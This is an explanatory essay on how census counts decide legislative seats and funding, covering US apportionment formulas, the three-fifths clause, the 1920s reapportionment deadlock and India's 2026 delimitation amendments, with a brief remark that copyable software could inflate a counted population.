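# Lessons from census fights for representing digital and artificial populations

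## How a population count becomes seats and money

A census is an official count of the people living in a country, usually with each person's age, household and address. Governments use the results to plan schools and roads, but fights start when they use them to divide legislative seats and public money, because one place gains what another loses. Dividing a fixed number of seats among states or regions, usually by population, is called apportionment, and it is the reason the United States has a census. Article I of the Constitution orders an "actual Enumeration" every ten years so that Congress can divide the House of Representatives among the states, and the country has held one each decade since 1790. According to the Census Bureau's *Apportionment 101*, a member of the early House represented about 34,000 people, and a member today represents more than 700,000. The totals also help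 determine how many votes each state casts for president, because a state has one elector for each of its House members and senators.

People arguing about a census often confuse who is counted, where each person is counted, and who may vote. The apportionment base is the set of people whose number decides how many seats a place gets. Usual residence is the rule that assigns each of them to one place, generally where they live and sleep most of the time. The electorate is the set of people who may vote. A nine-year-old in Houston adds one to the apportionment base for Texas but cannot vote. A soldier stationed in Germany lives in no state, but the Census Bureau (2021) adds overseas military and federal civilian employees, and the dependents living with them, to the totals for their home states. A retired teacher who has moved from Ohio to Portugal may still vote in Ohio's federal elections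 but is not included in Ohio's total. People who are in the base but cannot vote, like the nine-year-old, are counted non-voters. Most are children, but they also include noncitizens and many prisoners, and they are unevenly distributed across the country.

### The seat formula

Each of the 50 states gets one of the 435 House seats automatically. The other 385 go out one at a time under the Method of Equal Proportions, which Congress adopted in 1941. For every state the Census Bureau works out a priority value for its next seat:

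V = P / √(n(n + 1))

Here P is the state's apportionment population and n is the number of seats it already holds. The Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021) uses √(n(n − 1)) instead, where n is the number of the seat the state would get next, and this gives the same values. The state with the highest value gets the next seat, and its n goes up by one, which lowers its value. This repeats until all the seats are assigned.

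The table in Amstat News' *2020 Census Priority Values for Apportionment* (2021) shows the first few steps. California, with 39,576,757 people and one seat, has a priority value of 27,984,993 and gets seat 51. Texas gets seat 52 with a value of 20,635,702. California's value for a third seat is 16,157,143, so it gets seat 53 before Florida gets its second seat.

The square root comes from the method's aim of keeping relative differences in people per representative as small as possible. Suppose state A has population P_A and a seats, state B has population P_B and b seats, and one seat is left. If A gets it, the ratio between the two states' people per representative is (P_B/b) ÷ (P_A/(a + 1)). If B gets it, the ratio is (P_A/a) ÷ (P_B/(b + 1)). A should get the seat if the first ratio is smaller. Rearranging this inequality gives P_A/√(a(a + 1)) > P_B/√(b(b + 1)), which compares the two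 states' priority values.

### Minnesota's eighth seat and New York's twenty-seventh

In 2020 the last seat came down to two states.

| | Minnesota | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment population | 5,709,752 | 20,215,751 |
| Seats already held in the ranking | 7 | 26 |
| Divisor | √(7 × 8) = 7.4833 | √(26 × 27) = 26.4953 |
| Priority value | 762,997.7 | 762,994.4 |
| Place in the ranking | 435th | 436th |

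Minnesota got the seat, which left New York with 777,529 people per member and Minnesota with 713,719, a gap of 8.9405 percent. If New York had received it instead, Minnesota would have had 815,679 people per member and New York 748,732, a gap of 8.9414 percent. Minnesota's claim prevailed because giving it the seat made the gap smaller, by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

New York dropped from 27 seats in Congress to 26 even though it had gained about 800,000 residents in ten years. Kristin Koslap, a senior technical expert at the Census Bureau, said in New York NOW's *New York Will Lose a Seat in Congress by Just 89 People* that the state would have kept the seat with 89 more people, if every other state's total had stayed the same. Minnesota kept its seat by 26 people, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Minnesota Won New York's Seat by Counting an Extra 26 People* (2021). The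 two numbers differ because one extra person changes a small state's priority value more than a large state's.

The value of an additional person therefore depends almost entirely on how close a state is to gaining or losing a seat. In the American Redistricting Project's ranking, Texas was third in line for another seat and would have needed 189,645 more people to gain it. Nobody knows these margins until the count is over, so a state has reason to pursue every resident in case it falls just short, as New York did. Some states spent millions persuading people to respond.

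New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, doubted that the count "was accurate to within 89", as quoted in WVTF's *How 26 People in the Census Count Helped Minnesota Beat New York* (2021). He was right. The Census Bureau later ran a follow-up survey to estimate its own errors. *Census Matters*, a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says the survey found New York's total 3.44 percent too high and Minnesota's 3.84 percent too high, an excess of some 200,000 people in Minnesota alone. If each state's total is scaled by the survey's estimate, New York's twenty-seventh seat moves ahead of Minnesota's eighth, but Texas, where the survey found a shortfall of 1.92 percent, passes both with its thirty-ninth. The corrected totals therefore don't make New York the rightful winner, and the survey has sampling error of its own. Although the margin of 89 was calculated exactly, it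 means very little as a measurement of how many people lived in each state.

### People or voters

Once Minnesota has its eight seats, it needs eight districts, and it matters whether those districts hold equal numbers of residents or of eligible voters. Suppose two districts have 100,000 residents each, but one is a retirement suburb with 80,000 eligible voters and the other is a young immigrant neighbourhood with 50,000. Every resident has the same share of a representative, but a vote in the neighbourhood weighs 1.6 times as much as a vote in the suburb. Adding similar streets to the neighbourhood's district until it has 80,000 voters would make the votes weigh the same, but its member would then represent 160,000 people while the suburb's represents 100,000. Where the share of residents who can vote varies from place to place, a map that equalises residents will usually leave voters unequal,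 and vice versa.

In the "one person, one vote" cases of 1964, the Supreme Court required states to draw districts of equal population, but it did not settle whether that meant all residents or only voters. The Court took up the question in *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016). Texas had drawn its state senate districts by total population. Their maximum deviation (the percentage by which the largest district exceeds the ideal size, plus the percentage by which the smallest falls short) was 8.04 percent, within the 10 percent that the Court presumes acceptable for state legislatures. Measured by eligible or registered voters, the same map had a deviation of more than 40 percent. Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger, who lived in districts with unusually many voters, argued that the map diluted their votes and that the Constitution obliged Texas to equalise the number of voters instead.

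All eight justices ruled against them. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six, held that a state may draw its districts by total population. She noted that after the Civil War Congress had considered allocating House seats by legal voters but kept to the number of persons, and she quoted Representative James Blaine's argument that women, children and other non-voters might have "as vital an interest in the legislation" as anyone who cast a ballot. She also reasoned that representatives help constituents deal with the benefits bureaucracy and vote on school budgets, and that children have a stake in both.

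The case for counting voters also has a long history. In the same post-war debates, Representative Godlove Orth insisted that "each voter should have equal political weight". Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, objected that the Constitution's rule for dividing House seats among the states is a poor guide to drawing districts, since it guarantees even the smallest state a seat. He added that the men who wrote the rule were fighting over regional power. Ginsburg answered that political motives do not cancel an argument from principle. Her reasoning was enough to decide the case, because the plaintiffs had to show that the Constitution forbids using total population, but it would not be enough to show that the Constitution requires it.

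Evenwel's lawyers also suggested why the framers might have preferred total population for dividing seats among states but not within them. If each state's seats depended on its number of voters, a state could gain seats by extending the vote unwisely. Counting everyone removed that incentive but gave states a reason to exaggerate their populations. The framers partly offset this by using the same count to set each state's share of direct taxes, so a state that inflated its count would also owe more tax. Ginsburg found the distinction between dividing seats among states and within them unconvincing, but did not dispute that such worries had played a part.

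The Court did not decide whether a state may choose to equalise eligible voters. Texas argued that it may, and the federal government asked the justices to leave the question open. Justice Clarence Thomas would have left the choice to the states. The Harvard Law Review's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2016) quotes his complaint about the majority's "attempt to impose its political theory upon the States". In 2016 every state used total population from the census, and only seven adjusted it in any meaningful way. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that filed a brief in the case, counted 17 state constitutions out of 123 between 1776 and 1920 that used some other basis. It traced these exceptions to hostility towards particular groups, such as Irish immigrants in New York and the Chinese in California.

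Evenwel concerned district lines within a state. A separate text, the Fourteenth Amendment's "whole number of persons in each State", governs the division of House seats among the states. The two disputes can look like one because counting only citizens would hurt the same places in both. Rush, Hall and Barreto, in *The Importance of Counting All Immigrants for Apportionment and Redistricting*, calculate that after a switch to citizen population, California, Texas, Florida and New York would lose seats in Congress, and immigrant districts within those states would lose seats in their state legislatures.

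### Federal money

In the most recent official total, the Census Bureau's *The Currency of Our Data* (2023) reports that 353 federal programmes used census data to distribute more than $2.8 trillion in fiscal 2021, including over $700 billion in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. "Census data" here includes the ten-yearly count, the yearly population estimates that build on it, and the American Community Survey, a continuous sample survey. The Bureau does not write any of the funding formulas. The Project On Government Oversight later calculated a total of $2.24 trillion through 371 programmes for fiscal 2023, including $1.65 trillion for Medicare and Medicaid.

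These sums are the full budgets of programmes that use census data in some way, and a miscount would move far less money. There is also no fixed amount of money per person counted, and the watchdog group considers such a figure impossible to calculate. Some programmes, such as the Social Services Block Grant, follow a state's share of the national population. Others use the data as a threshold, so a higher count can reduce funding. For example, a small town whose count is too high may lose its "rural" status and the grants that depend on it.

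Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how indirect the link can be. States run it and the federal government pays a share of most of the costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid’s Federal Medical Assistance Percentage (FMAP)* gives the formula:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

The federal share must be between 50 and 83 percent. A state with average income gets 55 percent, which is why the factor is 0.45. Population is the denominator of income per person. If that average state's population figure rises by 1 percent while its total income stays the same, its income per person falls by about 1 percent and its federal share rises to roughly 55.9 percent. On a $10 billion programme, the increase is worth about $89 million a year.

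A higher population count would not raise every state's federal share. For fiscal 2027, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Federal Financial Participation in State Assistance Expenditures* (2025) sets that share at 77.32 percent for Mississippi, 51.36 for Minnesota and 50.00 for New York. Because New York is at the floor, a few more residents on paper would not raise its rate, though they would raise Minnesota's, which is just above the floor. The 89 additional people who would have brought New York a seat in Congress would not have raised its rate either.

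### Four ways to gain from a count

People who want a place to gain seats or money from a census can try to change who belongs in the population base, as Evenwel's lawyers did for Texas districts. They can also try to change where the rules assign people, since each soldier, student or prisoner counts toward only one place's total.

It can also try to change the arithmetic. Congress has used five apportionment methods since 1790, according to the Census Bureau's *Computing Apportionment*. The choice of method can affect which state gets a seat. The method used for the 1930 census, which goes back to Daniel Webster, divides a state's population by the average of n and n + 1 instead of the square root of their product. Applied to the same 2020 populations, it puts New York ahead of Minnesota, 762,859 to 761,300.

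The place can also add people. It can do this honestly, by finding residents the census would have missed or attracting new ones, or it can pad the count with people who do not exist, do not live there or are already on the list. Real people take decades to raise or have to leave somewhere else, and the place cannot show an inspector people it invented.

Software that can be copied would escape both limits, because its owner could start a thousand more copies in an afternoon, all of them actually running. If such systems ever had a recognised claim to representation, the owner could set the size of the population, and a check for false names would not detect it.

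## The three-fifths clause and what replaced it

The American states that practised slavery could enlarge their populations by buying people. The delegates who wrote the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 had to decide whether enslaved people, who could not vote, would count towards their states' seats in the House of Representatives. They agreed to count each state's free residents plus "three fifths of all other Persons", leaving out "Indians not taxed". This count would determine the state's share of House seats and of any direct tax, roughly a tax on people or land rather than on goods.

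Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* points out that free Black residents counted in full under the clause, which people often misread as a statement that a Black American was worth three-fifths of a white one. Delegates from the Deep South wanted enslaved people to count in full too, because that would have given their states more seats. Several northern delegates wanted to leave enslaved people out of the count.

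### A fraction borrowed from a tax dispute

Under the Articles of Confederation, the constitution then in force, Congress could not tax anyone directly and instead billed each state in proportion to the value of its land. In 1783 Congress considered billing by population, and southern delegates wanted enslaved people to count for as little as possible because each person counted would raise their states' bills.

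*Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* records the haggling on 28 March. A committee proposed counting two enslaved people as one free person. Oliver Wolcott of Connecticut and three Massachusetts delegates wanted four to count as three. John Rutledge of South Carolina would accept a half but thought a third was fairer, and Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted a quarter. James Madison of Virginia then proposed that five count as three. Congress voted for this, struck out the clause the same day, and returned to the ratio in April. Eleven states ratified the amendment, but amending the Articles required all thirteen, so it never came into force.

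In 1783, the two sides argued about how the work of enslaved people compared with that of free labourers. Those who wanted a high count said enslaved people produced less but also cost less to feed and clothe. The other side answered that people with no interest in their labour "did as little as possible".

By 1787 the debate was about seats rather than taxes, and each side took up the other's old position. Pierce Butler of South Carolina now insisted that an enslaved labourer in that state was as productive as a free one in Massachusetts, and he and General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney moved to count the two equally. In Madison's notes for *Wednesday, July 11*, Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts recalls that the slaveholding states had called enslaved people inferior when the subject was taxes, and Hugh Williamson of North Carolina replies that New England had then argued for their equality.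 Both men were right about the reversal. Each state wanted its own count to be high for seats and low for taxes, and most delegates changed their views on the productivity of enslaved labour to suit. George Mason, an exception, opposed counting enslaved people in full because he thought it unjust, although he admitted that it would favour Virginia.

### The bargain of July 1787

James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed on 11 June that the Convention use the three-fifths fraction of 1783 to apportion seats. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts asked why people who were property in the South should count any more than the cattle and horses of the North. On 11 July the delegates voted down counting enslaved people in full by seven states to three, and then three-fifths by six to four. South Carolina, which had just voted for full counting, was among the six. Wilson could not find a principle behind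 the fraction. He argued that if enslaved people were citizens, they should count equally, and if they were property, other property should count too. He thought the Convention would have to overlook this to reach a compromise.

Madison's notes for *Thursday, July 12* show how taxation made the compromise possible. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who opposed counting enslaved people at all, moved that taxation should be in proportion to representation. When others objected that this could not work for import duties, he limited it to direct taxes, and the motion passed without dissent. William Davie of North Carolina then warned that his state would never join a union that counted enslaved people at less than three-fifths. Wilson thought it would cause less offence if enslaved people entered the rule for seats only indirectly, so he suggested basing seats on direct taxes and direct taxes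 on the count. The delegates again rejected counting enslaved people in full, by eight to two, and accepted the compromise by six to two, with Massachusetts and South Carolina divided.

Morris later tried to disown the tax provision. The Heritage Foundation's *The Three-Fifths Clause* quotes him as saying he had meant it only "as a bridge to assist us over a certain gulph".

### Madison's case for one number

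In February 1788 a New York newspaper printed *The Federalist 54*, probably written by James Madison. It was one of a series of essays, published under the name Publius, that urged ratification of the Constitution. Most of it is a speech by an imagined southerner, who argues that counting enslaved people at a fraction is reasonable because the law treats them partly as persons and partly as property. Publius admits that the reasoning is "a little strained in some points".

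Publius also used the speech to answer an objection that William Paterson of New Jersey had raised at the Convention, recorded in Teaching American History's *Monday, July 9*. Virginia did not give a man extra votes in its own elections for the people he owned, and Paterson asked why it should get extra seats in Congress for them. Publius replied that the Constitution counts inhabitants and leaves each state to decide which of them may vote, and that every state would count some people it barred from voting. This is true, but enslaved people enlarged Virginia's delegation, and the voters who elected it included their owners, whose interests on slavery were directly opposed to theirs.

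The essay's last paragraph describes a safeguard against inflated counts that came up again in Evenwel. If the count determined only seats, states "would have an interest in exaggerating their inhabitants", and if it determined only taxes, they would want to hide them. If the same count determined both, the two interests would "controul and ballance each other".

Suppose a state has 10 percent of the counted population and pads its returns until it has 11 percent. In a House of 100 members, it gains one seat. If Congress then levies a direct tax of $1 million, the state owes $110,000 instead of $100,000. Whether the extra $10,000 deters the state from padding depends on what the seat is worth and how often Congress levies the tax. The state keeps the seat until the next census and can use it in every vote, but it pays extra only in years when Congress levies a direct tax, and pays nothing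 extra if Congress never does.

Clarke and Glogower (2026) find in *Apportioned Direct Taxes* that Congress enacted direct taxes only in 1798, during the War of 1812 and in 1861. None raised the sum Congress had set. For more than forty years before the Civil War, a state that inflated its population count would have paid no federal tax for doing so.

Madison had good reason to expect this. On 11 July he had told the Convention that everyone seemed to understand that future revenue would be "principally levied on imports and exports". Gerry doubted on 12 July that the tax rule could work at all, and Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought there would probably be no poll tax. Madison's reasoning about incentives is sound, but it depended on a tax that he did not expect to matter much. Edmund Randolph of Virginia had proposed the simpler protection of having the national legislature direct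 the census, because he thought the states would be "too much interested" to take an impartial one.

### Morris's objection

A federal census could stop a state from counting people who did not exist, but the state could still gain seats by importing enslaved people. Madison's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records that on 8 August Morris moved to insert "free" before "inhabitants", so that enslaved people would not count towards seats. "Are they men? Then make them Citizens and let them vote," he said. He objected that, under the clause as it stood, a man from Georgia or South Carolina who went to Africa and carried people off into slavery "shall have more votes" than a Pennsylvanian who was horrified by the practice. Southern states would "be encouraged to it" by the promise of more votes in Congress. Four weeks earlier, Morris had proposed a direct tax to compensate the North,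 but he now called it "idle" to suppose that the government could collect one across so large a country.

Others shared the objection. Paterson had already called the rule an indirect encouragement of the slave trade, and Rufus King of Massachusetts said he could never agree to unlimited imports if the people imported also counted towards seats. Minnesota State's *Debates on Slavery (1787)* records that Luther Martin of Maryland raised the point again on 21 August, and that Rutledge replied that he did not see how the clause could encourage the trade. Only New Jersey voted for Morris's motion. The finished Constitution also barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808 and capped the duty at ten dollars a head. *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, shows that it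 also protected the import clause from amendment until 1808.

Morris was right that imports would give a state more political weight, but a seat required 55,000 enslaved people, since Congress allowed one representative for every 33,000 people counted after the 1790 census. Planters could make so much money from enslaved people's labour that a small fraction of a seat would not have led them to buy more people. The clause therefore probably did not bring many more people across the Atlantic. But it did give slave states as a group more power in Congress as slavery grew, through births as well as purchases, and they would have lost some of that power if their enslaved residents had left.

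### What the clause was worth

The historian Patrick Rael, in *A Compact for the Good of America?*, estimates that the clause gave southern states 12 of their 30 House seats in the first Congress and 14 extra seats after the 1790 census. King later said, as quoted in Berry's *The New Federal Analogy* (2016), that five free people in Virginia had as much power in choosing representatives as seven in a state without slavery. This ratio is correct where there are two enslaved people for every three free people, because the three free people then count as 3 + (2 × 0.6) = 4.2, or seven-fifths (1.4) each.

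The clause also applied in the North, where slavery had not yet ended. New York got its tenth House seat after the 1790 census because of its 21,324 enslaved residents.

Rael also reports that the clause changed the result of more than 55 percent of House roll calls between 1799 and 1801, and credits it with the passage of the Indian Removal Act of 1830. But changing a House vote did not always change the law. Wilentz (2004), in *Garry Wills's Howlers*, points out that the House voted to restrict slavery in Missouri in 1819, and later voted more than once to ban it from the territories won from Mexico. Both measures failed in the Senate, where every state had two votes regardless of population.

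The best-known dispute is about the presidency, because extra House seats brought extra electoral votes. In 1800 Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65. More than a dozen historians have concluded that Adams would have won without the clause, and Garry Wills, in the New York Review of Books, also credits it with helping Jefferson win. Rosin (2018), in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, accepts that Jefferson owed 13 of his votes to the clause and Adams only two. Subtracting those votes gives Adams a win by 63 to 60.

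Rosin thinks the subtraction is too simple, because a Congress that did not count enslaved people would not have settled on one seat per 33,000. He expects it would have chosen a figure between 25,000 and 30,000, which would change how many electors each state gets. North Carolina chose its electors by district, and nobody knows how its legislature would have drawn a different number of districts. Rosin works through six possible figures. Jefferson wins by one vote at 28,000 and ties at 29,000. At 30,000 he has just under a one in four chance of winning, and at the three lowest figures he has little or none. So even on Rosin's projections Adams was more likely to win, though less certainly than the subtraction suggests.

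Wilentz also argues that Federalist manoeuvres in Pennsylvania, a strongly Jeffersonian state, gave Adams up to seven electoral votes that should have gone to Jefferson. He calculates that with neither the manoeuvres nor the clause, Jefferson would still have won by six to ten votes. This is a good defence of Jefferson's popular support, but the clause may still have decided the election that actually took place.

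Rosin makes a more surprising argument about 1824, when no candidate had a majority and the House had to choose among the top three. He argues that without the clause, Henry Clay would have finished third instead of William Crawford. Clay was Speaker of the House and might well have won there. The House chose John Quincy Adams, who had written in his diary four years earlier that "slave representation has governed the Union".

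### Emancipation and section 2

After the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, a thousand freed people would add 1,000 to the population used to apportion a state's seats in the House, up from the 600 they had added while enslaved. The former Confederate states stood to return to Congress with a larger share of the seats than they had held before the war, and white men would still fill all of them because those states did not let freedmen vote. During the secession crisis, John Landrum, a congressman from Louisiana, had complained that the South would have sixteen more members if enslaved people were counted in full, as freed people now would be. He was arguing for secession, so he may have exaggerated the number.

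Allocating seats by number of voters would have cut the South's share, but Congress decided against it, as Ginsburg recounted in Evenwel. The House instead approved an early plan for a penalty, the Senate rejected it, and a joint committee revised it, as Rosin traces in his history of the drafting.

The result was section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868. It gives states seats by "the whole number of persons in each State", a phrase now at the centre of the dispute over noncitizens. It then adds a penalty. If a state denies the vote to male citizens aged 21 or over, for any reason except rebellion or other crime, it loses the same proportion of its apportionment base:

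reduced base = total population × (1 − men denied the vote ÷ all adult male citizens)

A state that barred 40 percent of its men from voting would lose 40 percent of its apportionment base, including women and children. The table applies each rule to an imaginary state with 600,000 white and 400,000 Black residents, the same mix as in King's comparison. It assumes all Black residents were enslaved before the war and adult men made up the same share of both groups.

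| Rule | Counted population | Counted people per white resident |
|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths clause | 840,000 | 1.40 |
| Whole number, no penalty | 1,000,000 | 1.67 |
| Whole number, with the penalty for barring all Black men | 600,000 | 1.00 |

A state could still deny Black men the vote, but it would then lose all the representation it gained from counting Black residents. Berry takes this penalty as evidence that its drafters doubted that people without votes could rely on their neighbours to represent them.

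### Why Congress never applied the penalty

Like Madison's direct tax, the penalty offset a gain with a loss and depended on Congress to impose it. The amendment did not explain how Congress would do so. Someone would have to count the men each state had denied the vote, and Senator Jacob Howard warned in 1866 that this gave census takers "a rule which is so uncertain" that they would struggle to apply it, according to another Heritage Foundation essay. The question came up briefly during the 1870 census and then lay dormant for half a century, as MacNeill (2021) recounts.

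Counting the men denied the vote became harder as southern states turned to poll taxes and literacy tests, which did not mention race. A census taker could count the men who had not voted but could not easily tell which of them the state had kept away. *One Difficulty…of a Serious Nature* blames divided government and factions within the Republican Party for the failure to stop Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation and exclusion that followed Reconstruction. Southern members also had votes in the Congress that would have had to reduce their own delegations. In the 1920s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, with help from a Massachusetts representative, pressed Congress to enforce section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment, but Congress passed its next apportionment law in 1929 without applying it.

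The Jim Crow South therefore fits the middle row of the table. Black southerners each counted as a full person in apportionment but could seldom vote, so white southerners gained more weight in Congress from their Black neighbours than slaveholders had gained from the people they owned. Poll taxes and literacy tests also kept many poorer white men from voting, which concentrated that weight further.

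The effect again extended to presidential elections. Rosin (2025) attributes Woodrow Wilson's narrow victory over Charles Evans Hughes in 1916 to Congress's failure to apply the penalty after the 1910 census. This claim is also counterfactual, and some states might have let more men vote rather than lose seats. Black southerners still counted in full toward apportionment throughout, but most could not vote until after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which directly attacked the barriers to voting.

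## Stopping reapportionment in the United States after 1920 and in India since 1976

In 1920, seats in the House of Representatives moved between states only when Congress passed a law to move them. Members from states that stood to lose seats after that year's census could therefore keep them by blocking every bill. The historian Brendan Shanahan writes in Time's *A Century-Long Battle Over the Census is Brewing* that this was the only time Congress has failed to reallocate House seats after a census. India's Parliament stopped the movement of seats openly, by amending the constitution in 1976 to fix each state's share. In December 2026 it voted to keep the shares fixed until 2051.

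### Who stood to lose after 1920

The 1920 census was the first to find a majority of Americans, 51.2 percent, living in towns and cities, counting any place with at least 2,500 people. Over the preceding decades, millions of immigrants, many from Southern and Eastern Europe, had settled with their children in industrial centres.

Congress had usually softened the effect of such shifts by adding seats, so that a slow-growing state's share of the House could shrink without the state losing a seat. By 1913 the House had 435 members. If it had stayed at that size, eleven states would have lost a total of 12 seats under the method Congress had last used. Missouri would have lost two, and Kansas, Iowa, Nebraska and Mississippi one each, while California would have gained three and Michigan and Ohio two each. No state would have lost a seat in a House of 483, but in January 1921 the House rejected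 that plan and passed a bill for 435. The Senate never voted on the bill. A compromise of 460 seats failed in the House later that year.

The resistance came mainly from southern Democrats and rural Republicans who also supported strict limits on immigration. Some members said the count was wrong because the Census Bureau had taken it as of 1 January, when snow and mud made farms hard to reach. They also said that many farm workers had left for wartime factory jobs and might yet go home. These objections were plausible, and the census probably did miss some farm families. But the 1930 census, taken in April, put the urban share even higher, at 56.1 percent, so most of the shift was real. Blocking the bills also left the 1910 figures in force, and those were surely further from the truth.

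Academics meanwhile disagreed about the seat formula. Walter Willcox of Cornell preferred Webster's method, and Edward Huntington of Harvard preferred equal proportions, which tends to give small states more seats. On the 1920 figures, Webster's method would have given one more seat each to New York, North Carolina and Virginia, while equal proportions would have given those three seats to Rhode Island, Vermont and New Mexico. The other 432 seats were the same under both methods, so the dispute was no reason to leave the whole House unchanged.

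Many of the same members also wanted to leave noncitizens out of the apportionment base. Representative Homer Hoch of Kansas complained that his state would lose out because other states' counts included "thousands of unnaturalized aliens". John Rankin of Mississippi objected that California would gain nine seats after 1930, in part because of "thousands of Mexicans and oriental aliens". Mississippi's count included about a million Black residents, and the state kept nearly all of them from voting.

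The Fourteenth Amendment's requirement to count the "whole number of persons" in each state was an obstacle to these bills, but they delayed reapportionment even without passing. Fiorello La Guardia and Emanuel Celler of New York led the opposition, and opponents often argued that excluding noncitizens would be taxation without representation. James Beck of Pennsylvania, a conservative Republican and former solicitor general, accused the bills' supporters of attempting something close to a coup d'état.

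While the argument went on, California kept its 11 seats and Kansas its eight.

| Census | People per California seat | People per Kansas seat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 216,000 | 211,000 | 1.02 |
| 1920 | 312,000 | 221,000 | 1.41 |
| 1930 | 516,000 | 235,000 | 2.20 |

The states also chose presidential electors in 1924 and 1928 according to where people had lived in 1910.

### The Reapportionment Act of 1929

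Congress broke the deadlock by changing what would happen if it did nothing. Under the Reapportionment Act of 1929, the president sends Congress each state's population after a census, along with the number of seats the state would get in a House of the existing size. Those seat numbers take effect unless Congress passes another law. Members who wanted to stop seats from moving between states now needed a majority in both chambers, whereas before they had only needed to block a bill in one.

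The Act also avoided the dispute over rounding. It required the president to report the results under both Webster's method and equal proportions, and made the method last used the default. The two methods gave identical results on the 1930 figures. Twenty-one states lost 27 seats between them, including one each from Kansas and Mississippi, and California gained the nine that Rankin had complained about. The new apportionment, which counted noncitizens, applied from the 1932 elections.

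The 1929 Act did help members from farm states, because it left out the rules for drawing districts. The previous apportionment law, from 1911, had required each state to draw compact, contiguous districts with nearly equal populations. In *Wood v. Broom* (1932), a case about Mississippi's new map, the Supreme Court held that those requirements had lapsed. Rural members dominated many of the legislatures that drew the maps, and a state that gained seats because its cities had grown could now give most of them to the countryside. By 1960, the Georgia district that included Atlanta had 823,680 people, and the state's smallest had 272,154.

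The Act therefore ensured that seats were still reallocated among states, but it let district populations within a state grow more unequal until the Supreme Court required equal populations in 1964.

### India's freeze

Articles 81 and 82 of India's constitution originally gave each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in proportion to its population, and required a readjustment after every census. Indians call this process delimitation, a word that also covers redrawing constituencies. Commissions carried it out after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971, and the house grew from 494 seats to 543 (Patel 2026, *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different*).

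India's Parliament stopped reapportionment in 1976, during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had suspended many civil liberties. The Forty-second Amendment froze each state's seats at the numbers based on the 1971 census. The national government was urging states to promote family planning, and a state that succeeded would have lost seats to states that did not. The government that took office after the Emergency repealed much of the amendment but kept the freeze.

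The freeze was to end with the first census after 2000. In 2001 the Eighty-fourth Amendment extended it to the first census after 2026, as a "motivational measure" to help state governments stabilise their populations. Parliament still allowed a commission to redraw constituencies inside each state using the 2001 census, and this work finished in 2008. India thus did the reverse of the 1929 Act, making constituencies within each state more equal in population while letting the number of people per seat diverge between states.

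In 1971 Rajasthan, in the north, had about 1.03 million people per seat and Kerala, in the far south, had 1.07 million. Over the next forty years the northern states grew much faster. *Issues for Consideration* (Surya and Sriram 2026), a briefing for the New Delhi group PRS Legislative Research, lists each state's 2011 population and current seats, which can be used to calculate the people per seat. It also projects how many seats each state would get if the house grew by half and allocated its seats by the 2011 census. The last column shows how many each would get if every state's seats rose by half.

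| State | People per seat, 2011 | Seats now | Enlarged house, by 2011 population | Enlarged house, same shares as now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2.74 million | 25 | 46 | 37 or 38 |
| Bihar | 2.60 million | 40 | 69 | 60 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 2.50 million | 80 | 133 | 120 |
| Tamil Nadu | 1.85 million | 39 | 48 | 58 or 59 |
| Kerala | 1.67 million | 20 | 22 | 30 |

Kerala had 1.64 times as many members per resident as Rajasthan. The gap is probably wider now, but India has not completed a census since 2011. It postponed the one due in 2021, and the count now under way has a reference date of 1 March 2027.

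If India had held its census on schedule in 2021, the first census after 2026 would have come in 2031. Because the census was delayed until 2027, it counts as the first one after 2026, so the freeze was due to lapse as soon as the government published the figures.

### The votes of 2026

The government acted before that could happen, partly because of a 2023 amendment that reserves a third of Lok Sabha and state assembly seats for women. The reservation takes effect only after a delimitation that uses a census taken after the amendment came into force. Surya and Sriram doubted that a commission could finish the delimitation before the 2029 general election, since the last commission took about six years.

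In April the government introduced a constitutional amendment to end the freeze at once and divide seats by the 2011 census. The statement of reasons in the Lok Sabha's *The Constitution (One Hundred and Thirty-First Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) accepted that the freeze had "served an important policy purpose" but argued that migration, urbanisation and uneven growth had since produced wide disparities between constituencies. The bill would have raised the maximum size of the house from 550 to 850, and most states would have gained seats. Kerala, for example, would have gone from 20 seats to 22, but its share of the house would have fallen from 3.7 percent to 2.7 percent. Tamil Nadu's share would have fallen from 7.2 percent to 5.9 percent.

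Surya and Sriram also objected that the bill let Parliament decide by ordinary law when to hold a delimitation and which census to use. A government with a simple majority could have waited for a census that suited it or skipped one that did not. In effect, the bill would have given Parliament the kind of discretion that members of the US Congress had used in the 1920s.

On 17 April the bill received 298 votes to 230, 54 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The government withdrew the accompanying legislation and returned in November with a different amendment, the 132nd, which raises every state's seats by 50 percent, to a total of about 815, and freezes each state's share until 2051. Within states, a commission will redraw constituencies using the latest published census, which will be the 2011 census unless the 2027 figures come out first. The central government will appoint the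 commission, led by a sitting or former Supreme Court judge. Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026) reports fears that the ruling party could manipulate the boundaries.

The Lok Sabha passed the new bill on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, ten more than it needed, according to Prokerala's *Rajya Sabha* (2026). Nair reports in *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill passed with 363 votes* (2026) that the bill's supporters included the DMK, an opposition party from Tamil Nadu. The Rajya Sabha, the upper house, passed it on 3 December by 177 to 65, according to The New Indian Express's *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (2026).

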